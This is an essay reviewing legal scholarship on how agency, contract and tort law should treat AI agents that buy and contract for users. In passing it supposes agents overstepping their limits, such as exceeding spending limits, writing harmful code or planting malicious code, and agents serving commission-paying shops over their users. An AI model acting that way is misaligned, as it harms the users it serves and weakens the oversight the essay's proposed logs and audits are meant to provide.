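Law professor Deborah DeMott thinks lawyers should stop treating AI agents as legal agents. She led the drafting of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American agency law. In a forthcoming article, she calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and says it is the legal agent of neither. She reasons that software is not a person, so it is still a tool however independently it operates.

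DeMott thinks courts could still borrow the idea of apparent authority when a company presents its software to the public as able to make deals. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) welcomes DeMott's article but disagrees on this point. Mik, who had earlier criticised the trial ruling in *Quoine*, replies that a company is already responsible for its tools. Apparent authority also requires the customer to see two parties, a company and its representative, but a shopper who deals with Amazon's bot probably thinks she is dealing with Amazon.

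Mik's point is persuasive for a seller's own bot, but the borrowed rule could change the result for a buyer's agent, as Kerr's similar 1999 proposal would have. A hotel whose program exceeded its limit might escape the contract without having to plead mistake.

Agency law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, and DeMott and Mik also differ over extending that rule to AI. DeMott suggests that doing so could simplify litigation, because it would matter less that nobody can see inside the software. Mik worries that a company might then count as knowing all the information in its AI system, including information stored in a neural network's numerical weights, which is hard to extract. A court could avoid that by counting only the messages the agent received and wrote during the transaction, which a judge can read.

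Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts should stop looking for a program's real intentions and instead presume that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts would hold the people who design and use the program to objective standards such as reasonable care. Someone who replaces a human agent with an AI agent should owe no less care. If the program makes a contract for her, she cannot object that she did not know what it was doing.

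They argue mainly that the law considers people's actual state of mind largely to protect their freedom, and that a program has no such freedom to protect. For example, American courts make it hard for public figures to sue for defamation so that people are not afraid to speak.

This would change little in most contract disputes, because courts already judge agreement by outward signs. It would matter more in disputes over mistakes, where a judge could ask what a reasonable trader would have noticed, as Lord Mance did in *Quoine*, without having to find a person who knew of the mistake. It would also matter in tort, where Ayres and Balkin would give separate duties to the company that trains a model, the one that adapts it and the one that offers it to the public.

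The difficulty is deciding what was foreseeable. Gilbert + Tobin call reasonableness an uncertain standard for AI, because "the unexpected is to be expected". Kolt doubts whether a principal's liability for an AI agent should be limited to foreseeable harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because the exact route to the harm was new or obscure. That seems right, because a company whose agent can write and run code can foresee that the agent will sometimes write harmful code, even if nobody could have guessed where.

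Desai and Riedl trust engineers more than new legal rules. They use agency law as a list of problems for software designers to solve. One of these is loyalty, since an agent may favour a shop that pays its provider a commission. In its February 2025 guidelines, OpenAI told its models to put the deploying company's instructions ahead of the user's, which makes this conflict possible. Desai and Riedl propose training agents to be loyal and having them explain their plans so that users can stop a bad purchase.

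They go too far in claiming that an agent can buy nothing without the seller's cooperation. They are thinking of interfaces that let programs send each other structured requests, which a shop can refuse. But Kolt describes Operator as typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser much as a person does, and Perplexity's agent shopped at Amazon over Amazon's objections. Agents depend more on the cooperation of card companies, which still have to approve most online purchases. A provider that earns its money from commissions also has little reason to train its agent to refuse them. Some companies won't adopt the design without a legal rule, such as the one on conflicts of interest in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act.

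Kolt has the least confidence in the traditional methods of controlling human agents, which are reward, supervision and punishment. Bonuses and prison do not motivate software, and many of its failures come from incompetence, which rewards do not fix. It may also work too fast for anyone to supervise, and a second AI system that supervised the first could fail in the same ways. Kolt wants identifiers for agents, logs of what they do and access for outside auditors. He thinks liability should depend on who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to compensate for it.

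Desai and Riedl reply that Kolt tests software against methods designed for people, and that software is easier to monitor than a person. DeMott's view suggests another reply, that the law does not have to deter the program if it can make the company behind it pay. The law would still have to decide which company that is. If the user always pays, the loss often falls on someone who could not have inspected or changed the software. Kolt's test would often place the loss on the provider, which has the safety results, controls the design and is usually richer.

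Lee's *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* explains why agency law is hard to apply to an AI agent's developer. Agency law recognises the person who gives the instructions and the agent who carries them out. The developer is neither, yet it has a lasting and mostly hidden influence on what the AI agent does for its user. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Lee would adapt duties such as loyalty to cover developers.

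Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that courts should adapt agency law gradually because nobody can foresee every complication. UCITA, a detailed American statute of 1999 that only two states enacted, gives this view some support, since its drafters never defined the "electronic mistake" they wanted to excuse. But gradual change requires a steady supply of cases, and contract disputes about automated systems have rarely provided one.

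### Which questions to leave to the courts

Electronic commerce is a single historical case, and it supports some conclusions better than others. The 88 states on UNCITRAL's list drew on the same text, so they do not count as 88 independent tests. Germany is not on the list, and its courts reached sensible results on automated orders under the ordinary civil code, so the statutes may have mattered less than their drafters hoped. Card protections and platform guarantees might also have let online shopping grow just as fast under different contract rules.

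Legislatures should settle whether a contract is valid when no person reviewed it, and most already have. They did so with one short rule, which ended an argument that could have occupied courts for years. This precedent is a strong guide for AI agents because the rule does not depend on how a program reaches its decisions. A country without such a rule could copy article 5 of the UN's 2024 model law.

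A short statutory rule should also treat an order placed by a user's agent as the user's own. This would confirm how judges have mostly treated machines since 1970. Judges are better placed than legislators to work out who the user is when a shop, a provider and a customer all influence the same purchase. None of this requires making software a legal person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) separates legal status from attribution and concludes that attribution can solve the practical problems. The evidence is good for ordinary buyers and sellers but limited for agents with no identifiable person behind them. A legislature would have to require a named person before such an agent could trade.

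The law of mistake should stay with the courts, because whether an order looks wrong depends on who placed it and when, and no statute could list the answers. But judges need guidance on whose knowledge counts when no person was monitoring the transaction. *Quoine* is the only leading appeal on that question, and its judges disagreed. UNCITRAL left it out of its 2024 text.

American consumers cannot be sure whether they can undo an AI agent's mistaken purchases. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals do so if they had no chance to prevent or correct the error. But the section protects individuals only from errors they make themselves while dealing with someone else's program.

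A legislature could tell courts to consider what a reasonable person would have noticed in the messages the two systems exchanged. Where there is a reliable market price, the legislature could also set a fixed threshold for cancelling a deal, as stock exchanges have done. One divided ruling is weak evidence for a permanent rule, so the statute should set a date for its own review, which UETA did not do.

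Legislation is most needed on the provider's share of the loss. Courts have had little chance to develop a rule, partly because providers write the terms and many disputes go to arbitration. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that providers use contracts to disclaim responsibility for purchases, although a court might find an extreme disclaimer unconscionable. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* proposes asking which person or company was best placed to prevent the harm. When an agent ignores a clear spending limit, that will normally be the provider. Judges may decide the question well when it reaches them, but consumers have already waited a long time. Two businesses can negotiate how to divide the risk, so a statute could focus on consumers and perhaps very small firms.

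The history of electronic commerce offers almost no guidance on harm to strangers, and tort law is the better source. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of his work, Maarten Herbosch thinks tort law needs only small changes, such as treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect. He compares proving what caused the harm to a problem courts already handle in medical negligence cases.

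A harder problem, according to *Acting with AI (2026)*, is that the user may not have chosen the harmful course and the developer may not have foreseen it. The paper would keep ordinary product liability when the AI is purely a tool. When the user and the AI plan together, it would borrow the test for independent contractors, which depends on control. Judges are used to drawing distinctions like these, so there is a reasonable case for letting them decide the first cases.

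A volunteer who finds malicious code in her software project cannot sue until she knows whose agent put it there. A judge can order a company to hand over its records, but only if the volunteer can identify the company and it kept them. Legislatures would therefore have to require Kolt's identifiers and logs, as well as insurance for users who could not pay for the damage their agents cause.

Contracts between two AI agents are the hardest to judge from past experience. PYMNTS reported in June 2026 that disputes over them had "not fully arrived yet". *Quoine*, the closest appellate case, involved programs with fixed instructions. Companies that used electronic data interchange signed agreements with each other first and hardly ever sued.

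Kolt raises the possibility that one provider could supply both the buyer's agent and the seller's, which those companies did not face. Neither customer could easily tell whether the provider favoured the other, so few would sue. Stocker and Lehr argue that governing such dealings will depend on measuring how well agents bargain for their users. A regulator could measure this using records of thousands of sales, whereas a judge sees one sale at a time. Courts can still decide whether a particular contract stands. Legislators should require providers to keep these records and to tell customers when they supply both sides.
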